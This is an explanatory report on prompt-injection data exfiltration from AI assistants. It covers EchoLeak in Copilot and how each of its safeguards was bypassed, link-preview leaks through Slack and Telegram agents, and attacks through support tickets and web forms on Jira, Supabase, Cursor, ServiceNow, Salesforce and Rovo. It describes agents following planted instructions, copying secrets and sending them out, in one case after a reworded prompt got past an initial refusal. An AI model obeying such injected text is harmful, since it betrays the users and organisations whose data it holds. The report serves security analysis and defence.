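According to Aim Labs, the attack could leak anything in the model's context, meaning all the text the model was given to write its answer. That included the conversation so far, any emails, files and Teams chats that Copilot had fetched, and details such as the user's name. Cybersecurity Dive went further and said the attack could expose everything Copilot could access. Rehberger's 2024 attack made Copilot search for more messages, whereas Aim Labs' email made it choose from what was already in the context. By Aim Labs' account, the size of a single leak would therefore depend on what the employee had asked. A question about holiday rules might have exposed very little, while one about a planned acquisition might have exposed a great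 deal.

### Four safeguards that failed in turn

Microsoft had expected attacks of this general kind and had built several defences against them. The first was an injection classifier, which Microsoft calls XPIA (cross-prompt injection attack) protection. It was meant to stop injected instructions before they reached the model, but it let the email through. Aim Labs blames a shortage of training data. Injected instructions can cover any subject in any tone or language, and good collections of real examples are scarce. Ordinary business email is also full of instructions, so a classifier that blocked every message containing a request would be useless.

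Copilot was also meant to remove links to outside websites from its answers, and Rehberger had noticed in 2024 that his links no longer appeared. But it still missed some, so the researchers now had an attack that would work if the employee clicked one.

The third safeguard was meant to keep outside images out of answers, because the browser would load them automatically. It failed too, so the attack no longer needed a click.

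The remaining defense was the content security policy, which blocked the attacker's server. However, its long list of permitted servers included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request. The browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server with the private data in the address. Aim Labs had first found a similar service in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

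Willison described the Teams address as an open redirect, which sends the browser on to another site. Aim Labs and *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), instead describe a service that makes the request to the other site itself. *EchoLeak* adds that this request might reach the attacker from one of Microsoft's servers, in which case a company watching its own network would have seen only traffic to Teams.

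The employee would also have seen few signs of the attack. Copilot normally cites the sources of its answers, but Aim Labs could make it omit the malicious email, and counts this as another failed safeguard. Slack AI had also failed to cite the attacker's message. Reddy and Gujral say the victim would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image.

Three of the four safeguards were fixed rules, which Microsoft prefers to classifiers. But a fixed rule offers no guarantee in cases its designers overlooked, and an attacker who finds such a gap can exploit it every time. The same filter also handled both links and images, so the four safeguards were less independent than they look. This may be why Aim Labs counts three vulnerabilities in its main chain.

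### "LLM scope violation"

Aim Labs called the central step an "LLM scope violation". The term covers cases in which instructions from an untrusted source make a large language model (LLM) use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Aim Labs argues that an email from outside the company should have no influence over data from inside it.

EchoLeak could work even when every file setting was correct. By contrast, if a permissions error makes a salary spreadsheet available to the whole company, Copilot will quote it to any employee who asks, and an administrator can solve the problem by correcting the file's settings. In EchoLeak, Copilot opened files for someone entitled to read them, and a stranger's text then determined where their contents went. The attack broke no rule in Copilot's permission models, although Abdullahi (2025) wrote in *First Known Zero-Click AI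 Exploit* that it circumvented them. Aim Labs compares EchoLeak to a Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it, the standard setting for a confused deputy.

Better permissions would therefore have reduced the loss but not prevented the attack. Microsoft's customers can use sensitivity labels to control which files Copilot draws on, but Copilot still has to read employees' email to answer questions about it. Aim Labs said it knew of no administrator setting that could have stopped the attack. Gruss was slightly more guarded, telling Cybersecurity Dive that the default configuration had left most organisations at risk.

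Aim Labs and Willison disagree about whether the idea needed a name. Aim Labs accepted that EchoLeak was indirect prompt injection but wanted a narrower category. It gave the example of stack overflows, a type of buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Aim Labs argued that having a separate term for stack overflows was important to the development of "stack canaries", which make most such attacks impossible. Willison saw no new pattern, only the usual inability of models to take account of where text came from. Microsoft described the flaw as "AI command injection", which also groups it with earlier injection attacks.

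Gruss gave Goldman much the same explanation of the cause, but the new term suggests a different test. A check for scope violations could test whether outside text had influenced the use of internal data, however innocent the text sounded, whereas a classifier has to judge whether an email sounds malicious. Applied strictly, that check would also block legitimate work, as would the rule that David C passes on. Aim Security had a commercial interest in the category, since its write-up promotes a product that guards against scope violations.

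### Five months to a fix

Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 9 April 2025, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws. Gruss said that Microsoft attempted a fix that month but found more security issues around the flaw in May. Microsoft made the final repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Gruss called five months "on the (very) high side" and attributed the delay partly to the problem's novelty, because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Reddy and Gujral write of "emergency patches", which is hard to reconcile with their own timeline. Aim Labs withheld its findings until the fix was complete.

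A Microsoft spokesperson thanked Aim for reporting the issue "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted". Aim Labs said it knew of no affected customers either, although it thought most organisations using Copilot had probably been at risk. On 14 June the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded the flaw's exploitation status as "none". Microsoft runs the service and was better placed than anyone to look for signs of an attack, but it did not explain in its statement how it had checked for them. Customers could hardly have checked for themselves, because Copilot's answers would not necessarily have named the malicious email.

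Nothing in these accounts suggests that criminals used EchoLeak, but some later writing describes the demonstration as a real theft. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on attacks that exploit the memory of AI agents, calls EchoLeak an exploit "used for mass-scale data exfiltration from a production environment". The disclosure, Microsoft's statement and the CISA entry all contradict this.

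Microsoft said in June 2025 that it was adding further layers of defence. In July 2026 it began screening incoming email for injected instructions for customers on some of its business plans, as Microsoft (2026) told administrators. Copilot still had similar leaks after EchoLeak was fixed, and in December 2026 *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three more zero-click attacks on it.

### Why this case changed opinion

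Before EchoLeak, vendors could usually cite something that limited the danger. An attacker needed an account in Slack, for example, and Rehberger's attack on Copilot required a click. Anyone could send the EchoLeak email, and it could affect any Copilot user whose work question happened to retrieve it. Reddy and Gujral say that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. Warning employees about suspicious messages would not have helped, because they might never have seen this one.

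In January 2024, Microsoft closed Rehberger's first report, which covered one component of his attack, as low severity. It later scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 and rated the attack as requiring no privileges and no action by the user. According to Gruss, Microsoft's security staff told Aim that the finding was "super groundbreaking".

Aim Labs' claim to have found the first zero-click flaw of this kind needs some qualification. Images had carried data out of Bing Chat and Bard without a click in 2023, but only after the user had opened the attacker's web page or brought the attacker's document into the conversation. Aim Labs itself says that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at malicious material or severely limited what could leak.

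Willison considered EchoLeak an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Jeff Pollard, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Cybersecurity Dive that it was in line with earlier concerns about agents. They were right about the mechanism, since each part of the chain had a precedent. But EchoLeak was new in how little it required of an attacker, which made the risk much harder for security teams to dismiss. Gruss said that every Fortune 500 company he knew was "terrified" of putting agents into production, though he was selling protection to such companies.

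Reddy and Gujral go further, writing that such attacks were largely considered theoretical before EchoLeak, with no confirmed real-world breaches. But Rehberger, PromptArmor and others had already extracted data from commercial products. If "breach" means theft from an unwilling victim, neither those earlier attacks nor EchoLeak was a breach.

### The mitigations in the Reddy and Gujral case study

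Reddy and Gujral wrote their study about two months after the disclosure and published it in the proceedings of an AAAI symposium in November 2025. They used only public information and did not reproduce the attack or run any experiments. The study is useful mainly because it sets out the steps of the attack in order and matches each with possible defences. They argue that no single defence is enough and recommend layering several.

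Their comparison of eight measures includes a judgement on whether each would stop the automatic leak:

| Measure | What it would do | Expected to stop the automatic leak |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt partitioning | Mark outside text so that the model treats it as having no authority | No |
| Provenance gating | Answer from internal sources unless the user asks for outside ones | No |
| Output policy gate | Allow only approved formats in answers | No |
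| List of permitted or blocked addresses | Remove links to unapproved sites | Yes |
| Strict content security policy | Let the browser contact only the servers the app needs | Yes |
| Signed media proxy | Load images through an intermediary that accepts only signed, time-limited addresses | Yes |
| Human approval | Ask a person to review outside content | Yes |
| Monitoring of outgoing traffic | Look for personal data and suspicious addresses | No |

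These ratings are informed guesses. One sentence in the study says they show coverage "in our tests", but the table's caption calls them theoretical, and the study states elsewhere that no tests were run. Most of the measures expected to succeed act on outgoing data, which is the approach vendors usually prefer.

The rating for provenance gating is odd. Reddy and Gujral say in their text that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. That seems correct, because the model would never receive the instructions. The version in the table is weaker because it lets the user ask to include outside sources, and the malicious email could then be retrieved along with the genuine ones.

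The study advises vendors to adopt a strict content security policy that allows only their own servers, and only those the app needs. Removing every other company from the list of permitted servers would not have stopped the leak, because the Teams service belonged to Microsoft. Microsoft would also have had to examine what each of its own permitted services could do with a URL it received.

Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches gave customers options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications. They acknowledge that separating outside text from internal documents makes the assistant less useful, because it may ignore relevant information. A sales team, for example, could lose the assistant's help with most of the email it wants to ask about, because its customers all write from other companies.

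## 2024 to early 2026: link previews in messaging apps

Microsoft could fix EchoLeak on its own because it ran both Copilot and the app that displayed Copilot's answers. Many other assistants post their answers in another company's chat service, which may open the links in a message to make previews. Rehberger warned in 2023, around the time of his first reports about rendered images, that these previews could leak data. Slack still fetches the links in an assistant's posts unless the assistant's developer disables this.

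### Six apps in one server log

Rehberger recognised the risk after building a chatbot for Discord. Embrace The Red's *Don't blindly trust LLM responses. Threats to chatbots* describes how a model could summarise the conversation and add the summary to the end of a link. When Discord automatically requests the link, the summary reaches the server named in it. On 7 April 2023, the day before he reported the Bing Chat flaw to Microsoft, Rehberger logged automatic requests from Discord, Skype, Slack, Telegram, Signal and Microsoft Teams.

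When an assistant posts a link in a messaging app, the chat service requests the page to make a preview. Slack does this from one of its own servers. As with a rendered image, the request includes any private data the assistant has written into the URL, even if nobody clicks the link or reads the message.

Data can leak even if no preview appears. Five of the six apps in Rehberger's log received an error because the address had no page, but his server had already recorded their requests. Telegram and Signal each requested a series of increasingly long addresses, apparently while he was still typing. A missing preview is also poor evidence that Slack did not fetch a link, because Slack says its servers must fetch every URL in a message to find out whether it leads to text or to media such as an image, which it treats differently.

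For the same reason, removing a preview after it appears is too late. Slack's *Share links and set preview preferences* also explains how users can turn previews off for themselves, but this only changes what that user sees. Slack still has to fetch the page to show previews to the rest of the channel.

Apps differ in where the preview request comes from. According to MacRumors' *Link Previews in Popular Messaging Apps May Lead to Security Vulnerabilities* (2020), some fetched the page from the recipient's device, many used an external server, and TikTok and WeChat made no previews. At the time, the concern was that a stranger could send someone a link and learn their phone's IP address, and so its location, if the phone made the request. A request from a server would not reveal the phone's address.

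When an assistant's link contains private data in its address, the data leaks whether the user's device or the chat service's server fetches the preview. A fetch from the server is harder for the victim's employer to detect, because the employer's network would show only ordinary traffic to the chat service, as it might have with EchoLeak.

Rehberger returned to the subject in August 2024 with advice for people who build Slack apps. His example was a chatbot that can read websites. Instructions on a web page make the bot add something from earlier in the conversation to a link, and Slack fetches the link to preview it. According to Slack's documentation at the time, Slack previewed links by default even in "ephemeral" messages, which it shows to only one person.

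Willison, who had been writing about prompt injection for almost two years, said he had not thought of this route before, although Rehberger's first warning had been public for more than a year. If Willison had missed it, many developers of workplace bots probably had too.

### Why a private channel does not keep the data in

Rehberger's best-known example concerns a reference server that Anthropic published for connecting assistants to Slack through its Model Context Protocol. In June 2025, Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* reported that this server left link previews on when it posted a message, so an assistant using it could leak data to outsiders.

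The advisory describes a fairly careful user. Most AI apps ask for permission before an assistant uses a tool, but people tire of these requests and start to allow some tools automatically. Posting to Slack looks safe to allow, especially since an administrator could limit Anthropic's server to a single private channel. At worst, it would seem, a few colleagues would see a strange message.

That reasoning is sound for the text of the message, which only the channel's members can read. But Slack's preview software sends the same request to whatever site the link names, even if the channel is private or everyone else has been removed from it.

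Slack's previews give an assistant a way to communicate externally, the last of Willison's three conditions, even if nobody has granted it access to the web. A security review could easily miss this, because an assistant that can post only to one internal channel appears to have no way to send data out.

Rehberger demonstrated the leak with two Anthropic products. In the first test, a developer asked the coding agent Claude Code to analyse a source file that contained an attacker's instructions. The agent took an API key from a settings file on the developer's computer and posted it to Slack inside a link. If such a link points to an image, Slack requests it several times through different programs, so the attacker receives the key more than once.

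In the second test, a user asked Claude Desktop to read a document and post a summary for the team. Instructions in the document made Claude copy the latest message from another Slack channel into a link and include that link in its post to a private channel. Slack's server then requested the link from Rehberger's site. The user had asked for a Slack post, so a request for permission to post would not have seemed suspicious. The user would have noticed a problem only by reading the draft closely enough to question the link.

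Both tests used data that Rehberger had prepared. They show that the leak works from start to finish, but he gives no success rate. A model that did not follow the injected instructions would not have posted the link.

### A connector with no one to repair it

Rehberger reported the flaw to Anthropic on 27 May 2025. Two days later Anthropic archived the server and stopped maintaining it. He could not tell whether his report had prompted this. Anthropic was retiring many of its reference servers at about that time, and under its security policy it did not plan to fix vulnerabilities in them. After further discussion, the company told him it had no objection to publication.

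After the code was archived, existing copies remained in use and people could still download the package. Rehberger inferred from its recent rate of more than 14,000 downloads a week that there might be tens of thousands of vulnerable installations. Download counts are a rough guide at best, because automated systems often fetch the same package repeatedly, while a company can run one copy for months. Nobody has published a count of the organisations affected.

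As far as Rehberger knew, Anthropic did not intend to issue a CVE number. The security firm VulnCheck supplied the entry instead, and NIST's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025), a record in the US government's vulnerability database, gives its publication date as 2 July. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* lists all default deployments as affected and credits Rehberger. The published severity scores differ, and NIST had not added its own when the record appeared.

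Companies commonly check their software against lists of CVEs, so the entry gave security teams something to search for, but there was no update to install. Each company had to find out which employees had installed the server, then either remove it or make its own changes to the code. Rehberger expected that many would have to do this, and he also warned operators of "MCP stores", which host connectors for others to use.

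### Two settings in the assistant's message

A program that posts to Slack can turn off link previews with two settings in each message, one for text pages and one for media. Slack says that each setting affects only its own kind of content, so a developer must switch off both. Slack then neither fetches the link nor shows a preview. Rehberger recommended this in August 2024. In 2025 he added two lines to Anthropic's server to switch off both settings and found that the previews stopped.

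With previews off, the message still contains the link with the private data in it. A colleague who clicks the link will send the data to the attacker, as in PromptArmor's attack on Slack AI. Turning off previews therefore changes a zero-click leak into a one-click leak, which is a considerable improvement because the attacker has to persuade somebody to click, and a person who notices the link first can delete the message.

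Turning off previews also removes them from useful links. Rehberger suggests that a connector could offer a list of approved sites whose links keep their previews. The sites must be chosen carefully, as the 2023 attacks on Bard and Writer showed. He therefore wants previews off by default in any AI system that posts to a messaging app, with the list of approved sites as an option.

He also advises companies to use connectors made by the vendor of the connected product, because that vendor is more likely to keep fixing them. Slack now has its own MCP server. Following this advice reduces the risk of depending on abandoned code, but a maintained connector still needs the same two settings.

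### PromptArmor's public test

By early 2026, many people were instructing AI agents through the same apps they used to message friends and colleagues. OpenClaw, a popular example, works through Telegram, Slack and other services. In February, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* described the risk from link previews and invited readers to test their own combination of agent and app.

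PromptArmor set up a website where people could test whether a messaging app fetched the links in an agent's messages. If the app fetched a link to the site, the site recorded the request and showed the visitor what data had arrived with it. Visitors could "claim" the record and say which agent had written the link, or report agents whose links had produced no request. PromptArmor used these reports to display the riskiest pairs of agent and app and the pairs that seemed safe, along with a chart of the preview programs that had visited the site most often.

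Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom assistants, accounted for the largest share of the recorded fetches, according to SoftwareSeni's *The agentic browser attack surface you are not thinking about*. Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also lists Discord, and Slack with certain bots, among the affected platforms. PromptArmor singles out OpenClaw on Telegram, which leaked data under the default settings. When the user turned Telegram previews off in OpenClaw's settings file, data no longer reached the test site.

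These results show that particular combinations can leak, but they are much weaker evidence of which is the most dangerous. Participants chose to take part, so popular products and those with security-minded users would appear more often. SoftwareSeni plausibly attributes the large share for Teams to the number of companies that use it. It also calls Telegram with OpenClaw the highest risk "per fetch", but a count of successful fetches cannot support that ranking without the number of attempts for each pair, including those in which nothing happened.

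The same number of tests might also log more requests from Slack than from another app, because Rehberger found that Slack could make several requests for one image link. PromptArmor does not mention correcting for this. The names that preview programs send to websites can also be misleading. In Rehberger's 2023 log, Signal's requests carried the name WhatsApp, and Teams and Skype shared a name. If that was still true in 2026, a chart of preview programs could attribute one app's traffic to another.

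Reports that an app and agent are safe together deserve more caution than reports of leaks. When an app fetches a link, the site records the request, although it relies on the visitor to name the agent. When no request arrives, the site has no record to check. The app may not make previews, or the developer may have switched them off, but the model may also have declined to write the link or made a mistake in the address. A report would also become wrong if the developer later changed the setting.

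The test also covered only the last part of an attack. A request in the log shows that the app will fetch a link the agent writes, but it doesn't show that a stranger's message or web page could make the agent write that link. Apostol blurs this distinction by calling the whole thing a demonstrated exploit and the visitors' reports tests. A company that found its own pair of app and agent on the list still had good reason to change its settings, because it would otherwise rely on the model to reject every injected instruction.

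### The dispute over who should turn previews off

Slack leaves the decision about previews to developers. It still fetches links in apps' messages by default, but its documentation now advises developers to consider disabling previews for messages written by a language model. This makes some sense, because the developer knows which messages come from a model and can switch off previews for those alone. An app that posts links to a company's own calendar or news page can keep its previews.

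Relying on developers to disable link previews works badly when they have never heard of the problem or no longer maintain the code. Slack offered both settings, but Anthropic's server used neither. Telegram also offered a way to disable previews, and OpenClaw's developers passed the choice on to users but left previews on by default. SoftwareSeni expects most users never to change the setting.

PromptArmor divides responsibility between chat services and developers. It wants chat services to give developers control over link previews, and developers to use that control or offer it to their users. Apostol overstates this position by reporting that PromptArmor holds the chat services largely responsible. PromptArmor does, however, also ask the services for preview settings for individual chats or channels, so that a company could create channels that are safe for AI agents.

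Slack's guidance on agents gives administrators a large role in security, mostly through permissions. In *Data & security best practices for agentic Slack apps*, a post last updated in April 2026, Slack developer advocate Kemple calls security a partnership between developers and administrators. The post recommends that administrators approve every new app, review what each app may do and restrict those that fall short, but it does not mention link previews.

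One of its recommendations fits poorly with Rehberger's findings. Kemple suggests that companies always allow certain low-risk permissions, including permission to post messages, and reserve manual review for apps that can read channel histories or user details. Administrators can also have Slack automatically approve apps that request only low-risk permissions. But in Rehberger's test with Claude Code, the API key came from the developer's computer, and the agent needed Slack only to post the link. An administrator who looked only at the app's Slack permissions would have had little reason to investigate it.

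An administrator can still ask developers whether they have turned previews off and search for installations of Anthropic's old server, but checking every app this way is laborious, and the answer may change with the next update. The chat service can protect customers from neglected code more easily because it fetches the links itself. If Slack fetched links posted by apps only when the developer asked for previews, it would close this route for copies of Anthropic's server without anyone having to find them. Many ordinary apps would lose their previews until their developers asked for them, which may be why Slack has preferred to give advice.

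PromptArmor's proposal for separate preview settings for each channel would be less disruptive. An administrator could turn off previews in a channel where an assistant handles customer records and leave them on elsewhere, even if the assistant's developer had done nothing. People in that channel would have to open a link to see what it was.

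## 2025 to 2026: support tickets and web forms open to the public

Customers write support tickets, staff read them with assistants that can access internal records, and the replies go back to the customers. A single help desk can therefore meet all three of Willison's conditions without being connected to a second product. The replies themselves can carry data to an outsider, whereas an assistant that posts to a private Slack channel can reach one only through something like a link preview.

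Between June 2025 and the summer of 2026, six security firms published reports of leaks that began with a ticket, a web form or, in the last case, an uploaded file used in place of a ticket or form. Some vendors fixed their products. Others replied that the software worked as designed and that customers had chosen to use it unsafely.

### Who writes a ticket and who reads the reply

Customers of companies that use Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk product, raise requests by email or in a web portal called a help centre. Administrators can allow public signup and even anonymous access to the portal (Atlassian, 2026). In June 2026 Atlassian separated these settings for a sister product, Customer Service Management, so that a company could open one help centre to everyone and keep its other service projects restricted. A company that sells to the public can hardly keep strangers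 out, since any of them may be a customer with a problem.

Staff can respond to a ticket with a public reply or an internal note. Atlassian's *Communicate with customers and team members on work items using comments* says that "Reply to customer" makes a comment visible to everyone on the ticket, including the person who raised it, while "Add internal note" shows it only to the service team. Zendesk makes the same distinction, and its *Can customers see private notes* says that customers cannot see internal notes.

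People often mix up public replies and internal notes. In Zendesk, a staff member's comment is public by default, and Zendesk's *Changing the default privacy of ticket comments* warns that anyone who forgets to select the internal note will write to the customer. Administrators can reverse the default, but not for live channels such as chat. Jehan's *Changes to transition screen comment behaviour in Jira Service Management* explains that Atlassian now makes comments internal by default when staff add them while moving a ticket to a new status, partly because staff had been writing to customers by accident.

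A public comment may also reach more people than the one who asked. Atlassian's *Understanding watchers and request participants in JSM Cloud* describes two kinds of follower. Request participants are usually customers without a licence and see only public comments, while watchers are licensed users who also see internal notes. Zendesk's "followers" are likewise internal users and receive both kinds of comment. Customers can add participants themselves by sharing the request in the portal or copying someone into an email reply, but only a person with permission to edit the ticket can remove them. If the company has turned on email notifications, all these people also receive the comment by email, and deleting it from the ticket does not delete those copies.

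These labels control who can read a comment but don't reliably show who wrote it. When someone who is neither the requester nor copied on a Zendesk ticket replies to it by email, Zendesk files the reply as a private comment. An assistant therefore can't safely treat every internal note as written by a colleague.

### A connector that could write only to the customer

Internal notes protect data only if the assistant can write them. In a March forum post, *MCP Server for JSM*, Dejan (2026) described building an assistant on Atlassian's official MCP server to sort incoming tickets and write first replies. Every comment it wrote went to the customer and triggered an email. Dejan had wanted it to leave notes for the team, for example that a problem looked like a known bug, and called the set-up risky to use with real customers. Another member replied that internal notes were not possible and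 pointed to an open feature request.

A developer's post, *Claude MCP enhancement*, attributes this to the connector adding comments through Jira's general programming interface, which does not support internal notes. Jira Service Management has a separate interface for those, which the connector did not use. In June, Duong (2026) asked in *Atlassian MCP connector with Claude* when this would change, and an experienced forum member suggested having Claude draft the note and then posting it by hand.

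All of this comes from customers, but their reports agree and the technical explanation is specific. That explanation also means this connector could leak data without an attacker. For example, an assistant that tried to tell its team that another client had the same fault would have told the customer.

The behaviour may have changed since. A later post, *MCP tool addCommentToJiraIssue cannot create or update public comments*, reports the opposite fault, that the tool required each comment to be restricted to a group or role and so could not post publicly. An AI agent wrote the post's description for its author, so it should be read with some caution. Atlassian's *Supported tools*, updated on 2 November 2026, lists a tool that adds or edits a comment but does not specify who will see the comment. It would be sensible for a company to test the tool on a dummy ticket first.

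### Leaks through the ticket itself

The network security company Cato Networks published the first of the six disclosures on 19 June 2025, soon after Atlassian launched its MCP server. In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) posed as an outsider and used a Jira Service Management portal to submit a request containing instructions. A support engineer then used Claude, connected through Atlassian's server, to handle the ticket. The model followed the outsider's instructions, collected internal data that the engineer could open, and wrote it into the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

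The outsider never had access to the connector, but the engineer did and unwittingly acted as a go-between. In a post under the same title, Willison (2025) recognised his three conditions at once.

Waizel and colleagues showed the attack in a video but did not say how often it worked. Their claim that an attacker gains "privileged access" is a little imprecise, because the attacker receives only what the model copies into the ticket. That could still include another customer's complaint or the details of an unfixed fault. They described the problem as a pattern that extends beyond one vendor, and they did not report a fix by Atlassian.

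Cato's researchers proposed a rule, which Cato's product can enforce, that blocks or flags any use of a connector to create, add or edit something. Blocking would stop this leak, but it would also remove most of the reasons for giving a support assistant a connector. Flagging keeps the assistant useful, but a warning that arrives after the comment is posted is too late if the customer has already received the email.

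In July the security firm General Analysis found the same loop in Supabase, a database service for app developers rather than a help desk. An app's support tickets may sit in the same database as the rest of its data. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a scenario in which a developer asks Cursor, an AI code editor, to list the latest tickets. Cursor reads them through Supabase's MCP server. If a customer has put instructions in one of them, the model may fetch private records and write them into the ticket thread, which the customer can see in the app. Willison noted that this one connector met all three conditions.

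Row-level security, the Supabase database safeguard that determines which rows each user may read, did not help because Cursor connected under a role that is exempt from it. In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025), Supabase objected that its connector does not bypass row-level security, which stays fully in force, but conceded that the connector may run with higher privileges and had done so here. Both descriptions are accurate, because the database applied its rules correctly but they did not cover the role Cursor used.

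Supabase acknowledged that its defences had reduced the risk without removing it. It had wrapped the results of each query in a warning telling the model not to obey any instructions inside, checked that even weaker models resisted its test attacks, and experimented with classifiers. It now advises customers never to connect an agent to live data, and to use a development copy or anonymised records instead. It also said that no customer had reported a leak through the connector.

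Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, found a third version in ServiceNow, which large companies use to run IT support. ServiceNow's Now Assist includes several ready-made AI agents. Costello created an ordinary user account that could submit tickets but not read anyone else's, and put instructions in a ticket's description. When an administrator had an agent categorise that ticket, the agent called a second agent that could edit records. The second agent copied the text of a confidential ticket into the ordinary user's ticket.

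The agents could do this because they worked with the administrator's permissions, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to email record contents to an outside address and to make an ordinary user an administrator, the second of which is worse than a leak. But the attacker needed an account that could create tickets, so the demonstration is closer to PromptArmor's attack on Slack AI than to an attack by email from a stranger.

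A leak through a ticket leaves evidence, because the comment or altered description stays in the record unless somebody removes it. Staff who open the ticket may notice another customer's details there.

### From a customer's email to a developer's computer

A support ticket that passes from Zendesk into Jira may reach a programmer, whose AI assistant can usually access much more than a support engineer's. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, which Snyk Labs (2025) dates to 1 August, describes an attack that took this route. A developer asked Cursor to handle a Jira ticket that contained an attacker's instructions. Cursor searched the developer's code, found a login token and passed it on.

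The model declined the first version of the ticket on security grounds, but a reworded version succeeded. In a second test, which targeted dummy cloud credentials that Zenity had placed elsewhere on the computer, Cursor also refused several attempts before one worked. The External-File Protection setting was on at the time, but it did not stop Cursor from reading files outside the project. The refusals show that training has some effect, but they are a small obstacle because an attacker can keep sending support emails.

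Zenity describes two ways the secrets could leak. Cursor could add them to the Jira ticket as a comment, which would reach the sender if the company synchronised comments back to Zendesk. Cursor could also open a web address containing the secrets, as ChatGPT's browsing tool did in Rehberger's test of May 2023.

Zenity calls the attack zero-click, which is accurate in that the developer clicks nothing malicious. But the developer had to ask about the ticket, and Cursor had to be in auto-run mode, in which it uses its tools without asking each time. Zenity turned that mode off for the credentials test as a precaution, so Cursor needed approval for the final web request and never received it. The tests also started from a ticket already in Jira. Zenity describes how an outsider's email could reach Jira through Zendesk, which is a common arrangement, but did not demonstrate that step.

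Cursor's team answered within three days that this was "a known issue". It advised users to review each MCP server before installing it, to prefer servers that read only trusted content, and to list sensitive files that Cursor should ignore. Zenity also recommends the ignore list, but only as a best effort. The advice on choosing servers is hard to follow with Jira, which looks like a trusted internal system to the developer who installs the connector, but whose content may or may not be trustworthy depending on what someone in another department has linked to it.

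### ForcedLeak: a web form with no reply

Salesforce, whose software holds companies' customer records, has a feature called Web-to-Lead that puts a sales enquiry form on a website and saves each entry as a sales lead. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* gives conference attendees as an example of people who fill in these forms. Unlike someone who submits a ticket, a person who fills in the form receives nothing back. In September 2025 Noma Security showed that an attacker could still use a form entry to steal the details of other leads, and named the flaw ForcedLeak.

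Noma put instructions in the form. When an employee later asked an agent built on Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, to process the new lead, the agent also carried out Noma's instructions. It searched the customer records for sensitive information about leads and, as The Hacker News (2025) reports, sent the results out in a request for an image.

Salesforce's content security policy should have blocked the request, but its list of permitted servers included a domain that Salesforce had once owned and that had since expired. Noma's researchers registered the domain and, as Willison recounts, found the lead data in their server's logs. They owned the permitted domain, whereas Bard and Writer had permitted servers on which outsiders could rent space.

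Salesforce recovered the domain and corrected the list. By 8 September it had also begun to enforce "Trusted URLs", which stop its agents from sending output to addresses not on an approved list. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* adds that customers were advised to apply the same control and to search their existing leads for odd submissions. The search matters because instructions in a form entry, like those in the EchoLeak email, can take effect whenever an agent later reads them. Noma published its findings on 25 September, after the repairs.

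The new control and the corrected list address how data leaves, but they do not stop a stranger's form entry from steering the agent. Salesforce's spokesperson called the security of prompt injection "a complex and evolving area".

### Rovo and the web search setting

Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, works across Jira, Confluence (a company wiki) and any other services a customer connects. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack in which a user uploads a guide found online and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Hidden instructions in the guide make Rovo search Jira and Confluence, add what it finds to a web address on the attacker's site, and open that address. This sends the contents of the tickets and documents to the attacker's log.

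Rovo did not ask for approval before opening the address. A user who returned to the conversation later would see sensible suggestions for the tickets but no sign of the request. An investigator would have less evidence than after a leak through a ticket.

PromptArmor put the instructions in an uploaded file and mentioned support tickets only as another possible source. Cato's results from a year earlier make that source plausible, but PromptArmor's disclosure is better evidence of how data leaves Rovo than of how a stranger's text gets in.

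The case stands out because the attack still worked after PromptArmor turned off web search. Atlassian lets administrators do this for a whole organisation, and anyone worried about data leaks would expect it to help. The setting removed Rovo's ability to search the web but left in place the tool that opens search results, and that tool would open any address, including one that Rovo had just made up. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic both had rules against opening addresses that an assistant had made up. PromptArmor also found that Rovo loads images from addresses in its answers, the route that Rehberger reported to Microsoft and OpenAI in April 2023.

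PromptArmor reported its findings to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian thanked PromptArmor and assigned a case number. According to PromptArmor, Atlassian then sent no further reply for over two months, despite several reminders, and Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published. PromptArmor had given Slack six days before publishing, and Slack had argued with it during that time.

### Two exits, and a person at the start of each

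| Product and date | How the data left | What a member of staff did | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jira Service Management, June 2025 | Through the ticket | Used an assistant to handle the ticket | The real connector, in a staged support case |
| Supabase, July 2025 | Through the ticket | Asked Cursor to list recent tickets | The real connector, with a sample support app |
| Cursor with Jira, August 2025 | Ticket comment or web request | Asked Cursor to handle the ticket, with auto-run on | The real editor, with planted secrets in one test |
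| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | Web request for an image | Asked an agent to process a lead | The live product and its real list of permitted servers |
| ServiceNow Now Assist, November 2025 | Through the ticket; by email in other tests | Had an agent categorise the ticket | The real product, with agents and users that the researcher set up |
| Atlassian Rovo, 2026 | Web request | Uploaded a file and asked for help with tickets | The live product, with web search turned off |

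In every case, someone inside the company asked the assistant to do something. This protects a company less than it seems to, because a support team tries to answer every ticket it receives, whereas a Slack user could go for months without asking a question that brought up a particular planted message. Companies are also removing the need for a person to ask. Dejan's assistant monitored new tickets by itself, and Waizel and colleagues note that a bot or an automated integration could take the engineer's place.

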